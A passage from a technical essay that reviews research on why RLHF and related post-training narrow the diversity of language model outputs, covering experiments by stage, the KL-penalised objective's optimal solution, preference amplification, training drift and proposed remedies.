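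Summarisation is not an ideal test of mode collapse, because the source post limits what a good summary can contain. Kirk and colleagues accept that variety matters less in a summariser than in a chatbot. They also ran initial tests on models that follow general instructions and found no meaningful differences in diversity. They suspect this is because their measures suit short outputs, while RLHF models tend to write longer ones. Another possible reason is that these models came from AlpacaFarm, an earlier research project that used answers from text-davinci-003 as its SFT examples. If OpenAI's RLHF had already narrowed those answers, further RLHF would have had less diversity to remove.

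### Selecting with the reward model instead of training on it

RLHF scores an SFT model's answers with a reward model and uses reinforcement learning to change the model's weights. *Best-of-N sampling* uses the reward model but leaves the weights unchanged. The SFT model writes $N$ answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. If best-of-N answers were as narrow as RLHF answers, selection by the reward model would be enough to explain the narrowing. If they were as varied as SFT answers, reinforcement learning would be the more likely cause.

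With LLaMA, best-of-16 summaries of different posts were as varied as SFT summaries or slightly more varied, in both wording and meaning. Kirk and colleagues concluded that the reward model alone can't explain the diversity RLHF lost across posts. Best-of-16 summaries also beat RLHF summaries on quality, as judged by GPT-4, so improving quality did not require losing that diversity. The OPT results are less clear. Averaged over the five model sizes, the distance between summaries of different posts is 0.73 for SFT, 0.71 for best-of-64 and 0.69 for RLHF, so selection by the reward model accounts for about half of the very small gap between SFT and RLHF.

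The conclusion also covers only diversity across posts, whereas RLHF's large losses were within a post. Best-of-N can also produce very little diversity within a post. Suppose an SFT model tells two jokes equally often and the reward model always scores one slightly higher. Best-of-16 returns the higher-scoring joke unless all 16 samples are the other one, which has a 1 in 65,536 chance. This narrowing is weaker for long texts, because the 16 candidates will all differ from each other and from the next 16.

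Best-of-N also optimizes less strongly for reward than RLHF. An answer can become at most 16 times as likely under best-of-16 as under the SFT model, because it has only 16 chances to appear among the candidates. The ideal RLHF solution has no such limit. At $\beta = 0.05$, a one-point reward advantage multiplies an answer's odds by $\exp(20)$, or about 485 million. Real PPO training stops well short of that, but RLHF may still have reduced the summaries' diversity more just because it optimized the same scores more strongly.

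### A stronger KL penalty made things worse

Kirk and colleagues also changed the objective directly by training LLaMA with the penalty coefficient $\beta$ set to 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1. Higher penalties reduced the variety of summaries of the same post, even though a larger $\beta$ should preserve more of the SFT model's variety. The summaries were generally worse too.

The ideal RLHF solution can't explain this, because it approaches the SFT model as $\beta$ grows, and the SFT model had far more variety. PPO must therefore have ended up some way from the optimum of its objective at the higher values of $\beta$. Kirk and colleagues don't say why. One possible reason is that they kept most training settings fixed, and settings that work at $\beta = 0.05$ may work badly at $\beta = 1$, but nobody has checked this for their models.

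The result makes the test of the objective harder to interpret, because we can't predict from an objective's formula how narrow a model trained on it will be. If someone raises $\beta$ and diversity doesn't return, the cause may be the data or the optimiser.

### Stories and reasoning problems

In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) studied story writing, where variety matters more, and included the base models. They followed OLMo 7B and OLMo 2 7B, predecessors of Olmo 3, through each stage of post-training. Their 53 prompts came from a Reddit forum where people post story premises for others to write up, and each prompt had at least 50 human stories written before chatbots became widespread. Every model wrote 50 stories of up to 500 tokens for each prompt.

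Base models often respond to such a prompt with something that isn't a story. To prevent this, Peeperkorn and colleagues started each attempt with the first 20 tokens of a different human story. The 50 openings add some variety, so the scores understate how repetitive a model would be without them. But the openings were the same at every stage, so the comparison between stages is still fair.

Besides the Vendi score, the study used *recall*, the share of human stories that fall inside the region of embedding space that the model's stories cover. *Precision* is the share of the model's stories that fall inside the region the human stories cover. Diversity fell at SFT and again at DPO, while the final RLVR stage in OLMo 2 had little effect. Recall and MAUVE both dropped much more steeply at DPO than at SFT. MAUVE compares the whole distribution of generated text with human text, but it can't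 distinguish a loss of variety from a loss of quality.

A wider comparison of five base models with their finished chat versions found lower diversity in every chat version. The chat versions' stories were more like human stories (higher precision) but covered a smaller range of them. The chat versions were also less diverse when given the prompt in chat format than when given it as a text to continue. Some of the collapse therefore depends on how the model is prompted, as janus had noticed with text-davinci-002.

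O'Mahony and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, also followed models through the steps of post-training. They trained a series of models in a controlled setup and compared them with some open-weight models. Karouzos and colleagues cite the study as attributing the collapse in creative tasks to the reward step, which agrees with the results for OLMo stories. O'Mahony and colleagues measured the diversity of next-token predictions separately from that of finished outputs, and found that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. Two researchers could therefore blame different stages for the same model's collapse if they measured different kinds of diversity. The finding also supports gwern's complaint about the 2023 comparison of OpenAI's models, which measured only next-token entropy.

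On reasoning problems, the evidence suggests that diversity falls during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* measures pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. As SFT continued, pass@1 rose but pass@k quickly fell, and later reinforcement learning did not restore it.

For example, suppose a model solves each of two problems in 30% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@16 is 99.7%. If training makes it always solve the first problem and never solve the second, pass@1 rises to 50%, but pass@16 falls to 50%. A user who can check the answers and is willing to run the model 16 times is worse off.

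### Why a stage is not yet a cause

Diversity appears to fall at DPO in story writing and at SFT in reasoning problems. Even if every study had found the drop at the same stage, we wouldn't know the cause, because each stage changes both the data and the objective. When OLMo 2 moves from SFT to DPO, its training data changes from example answers to preference pairs, and its objective changes from imitation to reward maximisation. Peeperkorn and colleagues attribute the drop at DPO to reward modelling "according to human preference", but this phrase covers both the objective and the data. DPO might reduce diversity whatever the raters like, or the raters' choices might reduce it under any objective, and either would produce the same drop.

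RLVR came last, after DPO had already removed much of the variety. Its small effect could mean that RLVR is harmless to diversity, or that there was little left to remove. Peeperkorn and colleagues raise the possibility that after DPO it is too late for the model to adjust and learn much more.

Knowing which stage a model went through does little to explain its loss of diversity, and SFT is the clearest example. Skobelev and colleagues used SFT to restore diversity, but it reduced diversity in the reasoning study. Both cases used imitation, so the difference must come from something else, most likely the examples being imitated. The Olmo 3 results from Karouzos and colleagues are consistent with this, since the stage with the largest diversity loss varied with the training data.

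A cleaner experiment would train two models from the same checkpoint and the same preference data, one by SFT on the summaries that raters preferred and the other by DPO on the pairs containing those summaries. Neither Kirk and colleagues nor Peeperkorn and colleagues did this.

### A narrow default or a lost ability?

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, come closer to such an experiment, though they mainly address a different ambiguity. A model that always gives one side of an argument may still be able to give the other when asked. They call the tendency to give only one side *default collapse* and the ability to give the other on request *steerability*, and they ask whether post-training damages steerability too.

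They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of the six pairs of values, they trained one copy of a model towards each side, which gave twelve runs per model. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama-3.1. They held back every question about work and family, and a third of the rest, for testing.

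All three methods produced default collapse. Under SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all the held-out questions early in the first pass through the data. For GPT-4.1 mini and Llama-3.1, this comparison changes the objective while keeping the favoured answers fixed, and switching to imitation did not preserve diversity. That isn't surprising, since the examples always took the same side. The objective should matter more when raters are split, because SFT would train the model to reproduce the split, while RLHF with a small $\beta$ could magnify it.

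Steerability declined as well. Dierking and colleagues counted a question as steerable only if the model picked the individualist answer when told to favour individualism and the collectivist answer when told to favour collectivism. The models were highly steerable at first, but with more training they increasingly gave the answer they had been trained to favour, whatever the instruction. In RLHF and DPO, steerability fell further after the same number of steps when the KL penalty was weaker. The decline took longer to appear when models answered in their own words, and some models that no longer chose the opposing answer from a list could still argue for it.

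A model might fail in this way because it can no longer identify which answer fits the other side, or because it can identify that answer but doesn't give it. Dierking and colleagues tested this by asking the models to identify the answer that matched a described value. On most questions where the models failed the steering test, they failed this one too. The researchers then briefly trained Llama-3.1 models that had scored near zero on both tests, using only recognition questions. Both scores rose above 90% on held-out questions, while the models mostly kept their one-sided defaults.

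The quick recovery suggests that one-sided training had made the other perspective hard to reach but had not erased it. However, the recognition and steering prompts were worded similarly, so some of the recovery may be transfer between two nearly identical tasks. The training was also much more one-sided than any commercial chatbot's. The study shows what such training can do to a model, but it doesn't estimate how much steerability ordinary chatbots have lost.

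Dierking and colleagues also propose a remedy for default collapse, which adds a second penalty to the RLHF objective. A developer specifies how often each perspective should appear, and the model pays a cost for departing from that mix. In the ideal solution, the share of perspective $s$ is proportional to

$$p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(s)^{1-\alpha}\, q(s)^{\alpha},$$

where $p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}$ is the share under ordinary RLHF, $q$ is the developer's target, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1 as the new penalty gets stronger. If ordinary RLHF would give a 99/1 split and the target is 50/50, then $\alpha = 0.5$ gives about 91/9. In two preliminary tests on a Llama 3 model, a practical version moved the balance on one pair of values towards its target while the model learned to favour one side of another pair.

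### Did post-training mostly remove bad answers?

Most diversity measures count a mistake as variety, so some of the measured decline is an improvement. The question is how much.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, tried to measure diversity only among outputs of adequate quality. They turned 108 competition problems into open-ended programming tasks that described the input and let the model decide what the program should do. They counted a program as valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input. They counted two valid programs as the same if they gave identical outputs on all the tests, even if the code looked different. This method doesn't rely on embeddings or on ratings from another language model. They tested versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, from base models through SFT to DPO and reinforcement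 learning.

The preference-tuned models, particularly those trained with reinforcement learning, often scored lower on diversity measures that ignore quality. They scored higher than the SFT and base models on measures that account for quality, and also on 100 creative-writing prompts, where a GPT model rated both quality and similarity.

The result is a weaker rebuttal than it may seem. Suppose a base model writes 100 programs, of which 20 are valid, and these do 19 different things. A preference-tuned model also writes 100, of which 80 are valid, and these do 40 different things. The second model is better for collecting a variety of valid programs. But only one of the first model's 20 valid programs is a repeat, compared with half of the second model's 80. Larger samples contain more repeats, so Shypula and colleagues compared programs in pairs when they looked at valid programs alone.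 The preference-tuned models were less diverse in that comparison, but they scored higher overall because they produced many more valid programs.

The scores for stories combine quality and variety in a similar way. Each pair's score is the product of the two stories' quality ratings and their dissimilarity. In an invented example, a base model whose stories rate 0.5 for quality and 0.8 for dissimilarity scores 0.2. A chatbot whose stories rate 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.32, although its stories are only half as dissimilar. A model can therefore score higher even with severe mode collapse.

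For programs, then, some mode collapse remains even when only valid answers are counted. But a program that runs and prints something pointless still counts as valid, so some of the lost variety may have been worthless. The fall in pass@k on reasoning problems is stronger evidence of a real loss, because it means the model no longer finds correct solutions that it used to find.

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) raise a different objection in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*. They argue that part of the apparent decline in diversity comes from removing poor content, and that chatbots also put information into one long answer that a base model would spread over several. Asked whether to take a job, a base model may say yes on one attempt and no on the next, while a chatbot may give the case for and against every time. The chatbot's answers hardly differ, but a user who reads one of them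 sees more views than they would in one answer from the base model.

This is a good defence of repetitive answers to requests for information or advice. It doesn't apply to jokes, stories or random numbers, because a scarecrow joke can't include the other jokes the chatbot might have told. It also doesn't apply to Dierking and colleagues' results, where a model had to pick one side and kept picking the same one even when told to pick the other.

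For stories, Peeperkorn and colleagues provide some evidence that the lost variety included acceptable writing. They combined each chat model's next-token predictions with those of its base model, weighting the two equally but allowing only tokens that were already plausible under the chat model. Within-prompt diversity rose for four of the five models, and precision did not fall. The gains were modest, and precision measures only how closely the stories resemble human ones, not whether anyone would enjoy them. But if the chat models had lost only bad stories, restoring some of the variety should have made the stories worse.

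## Would the RLHF objective narrow outputs even with unbiased raters?

The stage-by-stage studies could not separate the effect of the RLHF objective from the effect of the raters' preferences. We can separate them mathematically, because the objective's optimal solution has an exact formula that works for any set of rater preferences. Suppose the raters have no preference for familiar text as such, though they may still disagree with each other or find one good answer slightly better than another.

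With raters like these, the ideal solution keeps answers with equal rewards in the same proportions as in the reference model. It magnifies any difference in reward, and the effect can be enormous at the values of $\beta$ that developers usually choose. Actual training can also reduce variety among equally rewarded answers, for a reason that the formula doesn't include.

### The ideal solution

Without a KL penalty, the objective for a single prompt is the average reward, $\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)$. An average can't exceed its largest member, so the model does best by giving the top-scoring answer every time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two responses, one of which 51% of raters prefer. An accurate reward model scores that response slightly higher, and a model that maximises the score never gives the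 other one.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this outcome distribution collapse. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training tried every possible text, the model would still end up with one answer, or with a few that tie exactly for the top score.

The KL penalty changes the objective to

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big].$$

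To find the best $\pi$, define a new distribution

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for $r(y)$ and substituting the result into the objective gives

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum.

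Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior belief about what to write, $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the strength of the evidence for each answer, and $\pi^*$ is the updated belief. On this reading, halving $\beta$ means counting every piece of evidence twice. They say the penalty preserves the original model's fluency and diversity.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) goes further and claims to prove that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is that $\pi^*$ gives a probability above zero to every answer the reference model could produce. That is true, but it guarantees very little, because an answer with a probability of one in a trillion meets this condition and users would almost never see it.

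The same paper usefully splits the penalty into two parts:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y) \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y).$$

$H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the model's answers, so the RLHF objective increases with their variety, weighted by $\beta$. But two answers have an entropy of at most $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, so at $\beta = 0.1$ variety between them adds the equivalent of at most 0.07 points of reward, which a modest difference in their scores outweighs.

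### Ties and near-ties

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes $Z$ and leaves

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} + \frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\beta}.$$

If $A$ and $B$ have the same reward, the last term vanishes for every $\beta$. Suppose a reference model produces one good joke 30% of the time, an equally good one 20%, and bad jokes the other 50%. With a small enough $\beta$, ideal RLHF nearly eliminates the bad jokes, and the two good ones rise to about 60% and 40%. Their ratio is still 3 to 2, so the model has improved without mode collapse.

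For answers that don't quite tie, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive what happens when raters disagree. Suppose a share $p$ of raters prefers $A$ to $B$. The Bradley-Terry model sets the score gap so that $\exp(r(A)-r(B)) = p/(1-p)$. Putting this into the ratio above gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

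If 60% of raters prefer $A$ and the reference model gives both answers equally often, the odds before magnification are 1.5 to 1. At $\beta = 1$, the trained model gives $A$ 60% of the time, matching the raters' split. At $\beta = 0.1$, the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives $A$ 98% of the time. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of $\beta$ at 0.01 to 0.1. The table shows how often the ideal model gives $A$, again starting from equal reference odds.

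| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | 99.97% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

These figures hold if the reward keeps its Bradley-Terry scale. Halving both the reward and $\beta$ gives the same trained model, so values of $\beta$ from different projects are not strictly comparable.

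The raters in the table may simply hold different views, without any of them being biased. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey question about the best way to reduce income inequality, where 55% choose a higher minimum wage and the other three options get 20%, 15% and 10%. If the rewards reflect these shares and the reference model is neutral, ideal RLHF at $\beta = 0.1$ produces a model that recommends a higher minimum wage more than 99.99% of the time.

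The same amplification can hurt problem solving. In another of their examples, 60% of the preferred solutions to a hard geometry problem use synthetic methods and 40% use coordinates, but only coordinates lead to the answer. A model that kept the 60/40 split would almost certainly try coordinates at least once in ten attempts. If amplification shifted the split to 98/2, the chance would fall to about 18%.

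Slocum and colleagues also apply the argument to synonyms, saying that when raters have no strong preference between two words, the ideal model will still choose one of them nearly all the time. Whether it does depends on $\beta$. A true 50/50 preference doesn't change the ratio of the two words' probabilities, and a 51/49 preference produces near-certainty only when $\beta$ is at the bottom of its usual range.

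But a reward model learns from a finite sample, so it can score two answers differently even if raters as a whole are evenly split between them. If $n$ raters compare two such answers, the estimated score gap has a standard error of about $2/\sqrt{n}$, so getting it down to 0.1 takes 400 comparisons of the same pair. Preference datasets rarely contain that many, and the reward model has to infer most scores from comparisons of other texts. At $\beta = 0.05$, an accidental gap of 0.1 turns an even split between the two answers into 88/12, so noise in the data can narrow the outputs even when the raters are unbiased.

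Small reward differences also matter when they apply to a whole class of answers. Suppose a reference model ends one story in a thousand with a wedding, and the reward model scores every wedding ending half a point above every other ending. At $\beta = 0.05$, the half point multiplies the odds of a wedding ending by about 22,000, so 96% of the stories end with a wedding.

Some of this amplification is desirable. Slocum and colleagues report that raters disagreed 37% of the time on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of chat preferences, and much of that may have been random error. If 60% of raters choose the correct answer and 40% make a mistake, a model that gives the correct answer 98% of the time is better than one that copies the raters' error rate. Paul Christiano made a related point about text-davinci-002, arguing that a model that assigns a claim an 80% chance of being true should answer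 "probably" every time, rather than "yes" four times out of five and "no" the fifth. The formula treats divided opinion and noisy measurement the same way, although only noise should be turned into near-certainty.

### What the reference model contributes

Xiao and colleagues use the term *preference collapse* for a model that virtually disregards minority preferences. They attribute this more to the reference model than to a small $\beta$. Even at $\beta = 1$, the trained model reproduces the raters' split only if the reference model gave the two answers equally often. For example, if raters prefer $A$ by 60 to 40 and the reference model already favoured it by 99 to 1, the trained model gives $A$ 99.3% of the time. If the reference model instead favoured $B$ by 99 to 1, the trained model gives $A$ only 1.5% of the time.

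Xiao and colleagues show that this effect persists even with an "oracle" reward model that represents human preferences perfectly. It also persists if another divergence from the same family (the f-divergences) replaces KL, because the reference model's probabilities still enter the solution.

They looked for such lopsided reference models by sampling two responses to each prompt from OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B. The reference model's relative preference between the two was very often close to 0% or 100%, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. They suspect that differences in length explain much of this, since a text's probability shrinks with every token.

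The result is weaker evidence about opinions than the term "preference collapse" implies. If two 200-token answers differ in log-probability by an average of 0.05 nats per token, one is about 22,000 times as likely as the other, even if both argue for the same view. Checking whether a model has dropped a minority view would require adding up the probabilities of all the texts that express it.

Slocum and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues both blame the KL penalty for lost diversity, while Korbak and colleagues credit it with preserving diversity. They disagree because they compare the penalty with different alternatives. A model trained with the penalty is more varied than one trained on reward alone. It is usually less varied than its raters' preferences, because the penalty's weight, $\beta$, is well below 1, and it also inherits any imbalance in the reference model. Removing the penalty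 would reduce the model's diversity further.

### Does it matter which KL the penalty uses?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, make the boldest case against the objective. They conclude that even a perfectly trained model often wouldn't be diverse with common settings. They call a solution multimodal if all the high-reward answers have high probability. The optimal solution has a single peak in two common situations: when $\beta$ is small and rewards differ, and when rewards are equal but the reference model strongly favours one answer.

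In the first situation, with $\beta = 0.001$, which they describe as common, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one answer more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as another that was equally likely before training. The other situation is weaker evidence against the objective. If the reference model told one joke 99 times as often as another and the trained model still does, training has kept an imbalance it did not create. The objective is "designed to mode collapse" there only in the sense that nothing in it restores lost variety.

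When the better answer is also the rarer one, $\beta$ determines which dominates. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated a case in which a common answer had a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one a reward of 1. The formula predicts that they are equally likely at a $\beta$ of about 0.13. As predicted, the common answer was more likely at 0.15 and the rare one at 0.10. In a case like this, only a narrow range of $\beta$ gives both answers a substantial share.

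Minimising reverse or forward KL divergence leads to the same distribution when the model is flexible enough to match the target. People often blame the collapse on RLHF's reverse KL penalty because reverse KL has a reputation for settling on one peak of a target, and forward KL for covering all of them. GX-Chen and colleagues explain that this reputation comes from fitting models that are too simple for the target, such as a single bell curve fitted to a distribution with two peaks.

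In RLHF, changing the direction of the penalty changes the target itself. With a forward KL penalty, the ideal solution is

$$\pi^*_{\mathrm{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)},$$

where the constant $\Lambda$ is larger than the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to 1. Tied answers still keep their reference ratio. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the strength of the penalty, the size of the reward differences and the reference probabilities matter more than its direction.

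In a worked example, forward KL preserves more variety than reverse KL at the same small $\beta$, but not enough to prevent collapse at the smallest values. The example has two jokes that start out equally likely and differ in reward by 0.1. At $\beta = 0.1$, reverse KL gives a 73/27 split and forward KL gives 71/29. At $\beta = 0.02$, the splits are 99.3/0.7 and 91/9. At $\beta = 0.001$, reverse KL effectively eliminates the lower-reward joke, while forward KL still leaves it 0.5% of the answers.

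Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) disagree with this diagnosis. In their study of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), they argue that researchers focused on the "mode-seeking" reverse KL and so overlooked other divergences as a remedy. Both views could be right, because GX-Chen and colleagues analyze optimal solutions, which real training doesn't reach. The choice of divergence could still affect how much variety the model loses during training.

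### A score for one answer can't ask for variety

In a comment on janus's essay, Christiano raised a limitation unrelated to $\beta$. A reward model scores one completion of one prompt, but many copies of the chatbot are answering at once. How much people value a completion can therefore depend on what else the model writes, as when the thousandth scarecrow joke is worth less than the first.

A reward for single answers cannot represent a user's preference for a mixture of two answers over either one alone, however many ratings that user provides. If answers $A$ and $B$ both have a reward of 5, an even mixture of them also averages 5. If their rewards differ, the mixture averages less than the better answer.

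When a user asks for a random number from 1 to 100, every number is an acceptable answer, so honest raters would score them equally and the ideal model would keep the reference model's uneven probabilities. Suppose the reference model outputs 42 ten times as often as 97. At $\beta = 0.05$, the two become equally likely only if 97 scores 0.115 points higher, so 53% of raters would have to prefer it. Raters would need to know that the model overuses 42, and by how much. The reward model would then need thousands of comparisons to measure a 53/47 preference accurately. Christiano thought that RLHF would reach a reasonable random strategy in the limit, but that it might take orders of magnitude more labels.

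gwern suggested another way in which a single score loses variety. A base model has to guess what sort of person wrote the text it is continuing, and its answers vary partly because many kinds of people could have written it. Preference training replaces those people with one blended rater, so that part of the variety disappears. This would explain why janus still got varied numbers from a simulated Python session, since different people's interpreters all behave the same way and the session leaves no author to guess. It is an interesting idea, but gwern did not test it, and he was assuming that text-davinci-002 had gone through RLHF.

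### How tied answers can drift apart during training

The ideal solution preserves ties, but training may not get there. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a model that chooses among a fixed set of answers and learns only from reward. Let $p_i$ be the current probability of answer $i$, and let its advantage $a_i$ be its reward minus the average reward of the model's current answers. Gradient ascent then changes the ratio of two answers at the rate

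$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j.$$

The probabilities appear on the right because a model learns from the answers it produces. If two answers are equally good but the model gives one more often, that answer gets more reinforcement and then appears even more often.

The earlier example with the good and bad jokes shows the effect. The model starts with 30% and 20% for the two good jokes, which earn a reward of 1, and 50% for bad jokes, which earn 0. Counting the bad jokes as a single answer, the equation can be solved exactly:

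| Share of bad jokes left | Split between the two good jokes |
|---|---|
| 50% (start) | 60/40 |
| 10% | 69/31 |
| 1% | 83/17 |
| 0.1% | 93/7 |

In the ideal solution with a KL penalty, the split would still be 60/40.

Sinha and colleagues describe the drift as exponential and the collapse as inevitable, which is an overstatement when answers are tied. As the bad jokes disappear, the average reward approaches 1 and the advantage of both good jokes approaches zero, so the ratio in the example keeps growing, but more and more slowly. The paper's abstract also says that the log ratio changes in proportion to the difference in reward. Under that rule alone, tied answers would never separate. They separate because of the factor of $p_i$ in the theorem.

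They add that the result holds with or without KL regularisation, as long as the objective is still expected return. A KL penalty changes the objective, though. It reduces the advantage of an answer that has risen above its share in the reference model, which pulls tied answers back towards their original ratio. With a small $\beta$ the pull is weak, and training may end long before it has undone the drift. Without a penalty, every split between the good answers is equally optimal, so the final split depends on the path of training.

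Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each answer's reward by its current probability, which cancels the $p_i$. In practice, they sample a group of answers and divide each reward by the share of the group that gave the same answer. Their theory predicts that answers will then appear in proportion to their rewards, so equally rewarded answers become equally likely. They tested this on a grid with four equally good regions. GRPO, a standard algorithm, put most of its probability on one region even with an entropy bonus, while the corrected version found all four.

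The correction requires a way to tell when two answers are the same, which is easy for grid squares but hard for jokes. Sampling answers in proportion to their reward can also be a poor goal. If ten good answers each have a reward of 1 and a thousand bad ones each have a reward of 0.1, the bad ones would make up 91% of the output. The method suits tasks where wrong answers get zero reward.

### Narrowing without human preferences

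RLVR can test these arguments because raters' preferences play no part at that stage. In a very simple test, GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, for a random number that was either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. They repeated the training with different values of $\beta$ and random seeds. All but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single number.

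This result fits the drift during training better than the ideal solution, which GX-Chen and colleagues use to explain it. The ideal solution would keep the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Most of the collapsed runs instead settled on 1, which the starting model favoured, and the rest apparently settled on 2. Ideal RLHF can't make a run settle on 2, because it never reverses the order of answers with equal rewards, but reinforcement can produce this outcome by amplifying early luck in sampling.

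Larger experiments on mathematics also show narrowing. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a standard set of mathematics problems for 20 epochs, or passes through the data, with eight attempts per problem, and tested it on two harder benchmarks. Between epochs 5 and 20, the model's success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) barely moved, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems it could solve at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

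Their explanation combines the drift with effort wasted on problems the model can already solve. A model that solves a problem in one of eight attempts would almost certainly solve it at least once in 256, so further training on that problem can't expand what the model is able to solve. The training still favours the solutions the model already samples most. By the end of training, the model solved 64% of the training problems in at least seven of eight attempts, up from 16%.

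Chen and colleagues also restricted training to problems on which all eight attempts had failed. Pass@256 on difficult benchmarks then rose above that of the starting model. Training on problems with higher success rates lowered pass@256, and the drop grew with the success rate. The reward rule was the same throughout, so the choice of training problems strongly affects how much a given objective narrows the model. This weakens RLVR as evidence that the objective itself causes narrowing.

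Pass@256 is also an indirect measure, because it tracks whether the model finds any correct solution rather than how many kinds it finds. But the fall in pass@256 can't come from raters who prefer familiar text, because there were no raters. Narrowing can therefore occur without human preference data, at least in reasoning tasks. Earlier data still matter, because they determine which solutions the model favours when RLVR begins.

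The results don't show how much of an ordinary chatbot's repetitiveness arises this way. In OLMo 2, the RLVR stage had little effect on the variety of stories, possibly because DPO had already removed so much of it. Many RLVR recipes have no KL penalty, as RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* notes, so they lack the one term that would bring the probabilities of equally rewarded answers back together.

### Can a larger β or early stopping solve the problem?

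A defender of RLHF can blame the settings, since the objective doesn't require $\beta$ to be 0.1 or less, and at $\beta = 1$ the ideal model doesn't exaggerate the raters' preferences at all. But the same $\beta$ applies to differences in both taste and quality. The next table compares two pairs of answers, each starting from equal reference odds. In the first pair, both answers are good and raters split 60/40. In the second, raters prefer the good answer by 90 to 10.

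| β | Two good answers | Share of the bad answer in the second pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60/40 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 69/31 | 1.2% |
| 0.3 | 79/21 | 0.07% |
| 0.1 | 98/2 | under one in a billion |

A $\beta$ between 0.3 and 0.5 looks like a reasonable compromise here, but less so if the reference model produces many more bad answers than good ones. With ten times as many, 11% of answers are still bad at $\beta = 0.5$. The table also assumes ideal training. In practice, when Kirk and colleagues raised $\beta$ to 0.5 and 1, their models' summaries became worse and less varied.

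Stopping training early has much the same effect as a larger KL penalty. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), adding an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance from where it began. At the same distance, the penalty raises the reward model's score but not the true reward. Xiao and colleagues object that stopping early can reduce the bias but not remove it, because training still moves the model toward the same lopsided solution.

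KL distance also doesn't distinguish between good and bad changes. Eliminating half of a model's answers while leaving the proportions of the rest alone gives a KL distance of $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, whether the lost half consisted of errors or good jokes. A limit on the distance therefore restrains both improvement and narrowing. How much performance either defence sacrifices depends on what training is still improving. For Chen and colleagues, stopping at epoch 5 would have lowered pass@1 by 0.4 points but preserved 4.6 points of pass@256, a worthwhile trade for anyone who can check several attempts.

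Developers may not notice such trade-offs if they choose their settings by looking at one answer at a time. A reader of janus's essay pointed out that OpenAI had compared KL limits for WebGPT, a model that answered questions by searching the web, by asking people how factual its answers were, so variety didn't count. The reader suggested showing evaluators three answers from each model for tasks like inventing story ideas, and expected them to choose a much tighter limit.

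## What is typicality bias, and how strong is the evidence for it in preference data?

In the ideal RLHF solution, equally good answers keep their original proportions, but only if raters score them equally. In *Verbalized Sampling* (posted in October 2025 and accepted for 2026 by ICML, a machine-learning conference), Zhang and colleagues argue that typicality bias, a preference for familiar text, keeps raters from doing so. They present this bias as a cause in the data that worsens the known effects of the training algorithms.

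### The psychology behind the hypothesis

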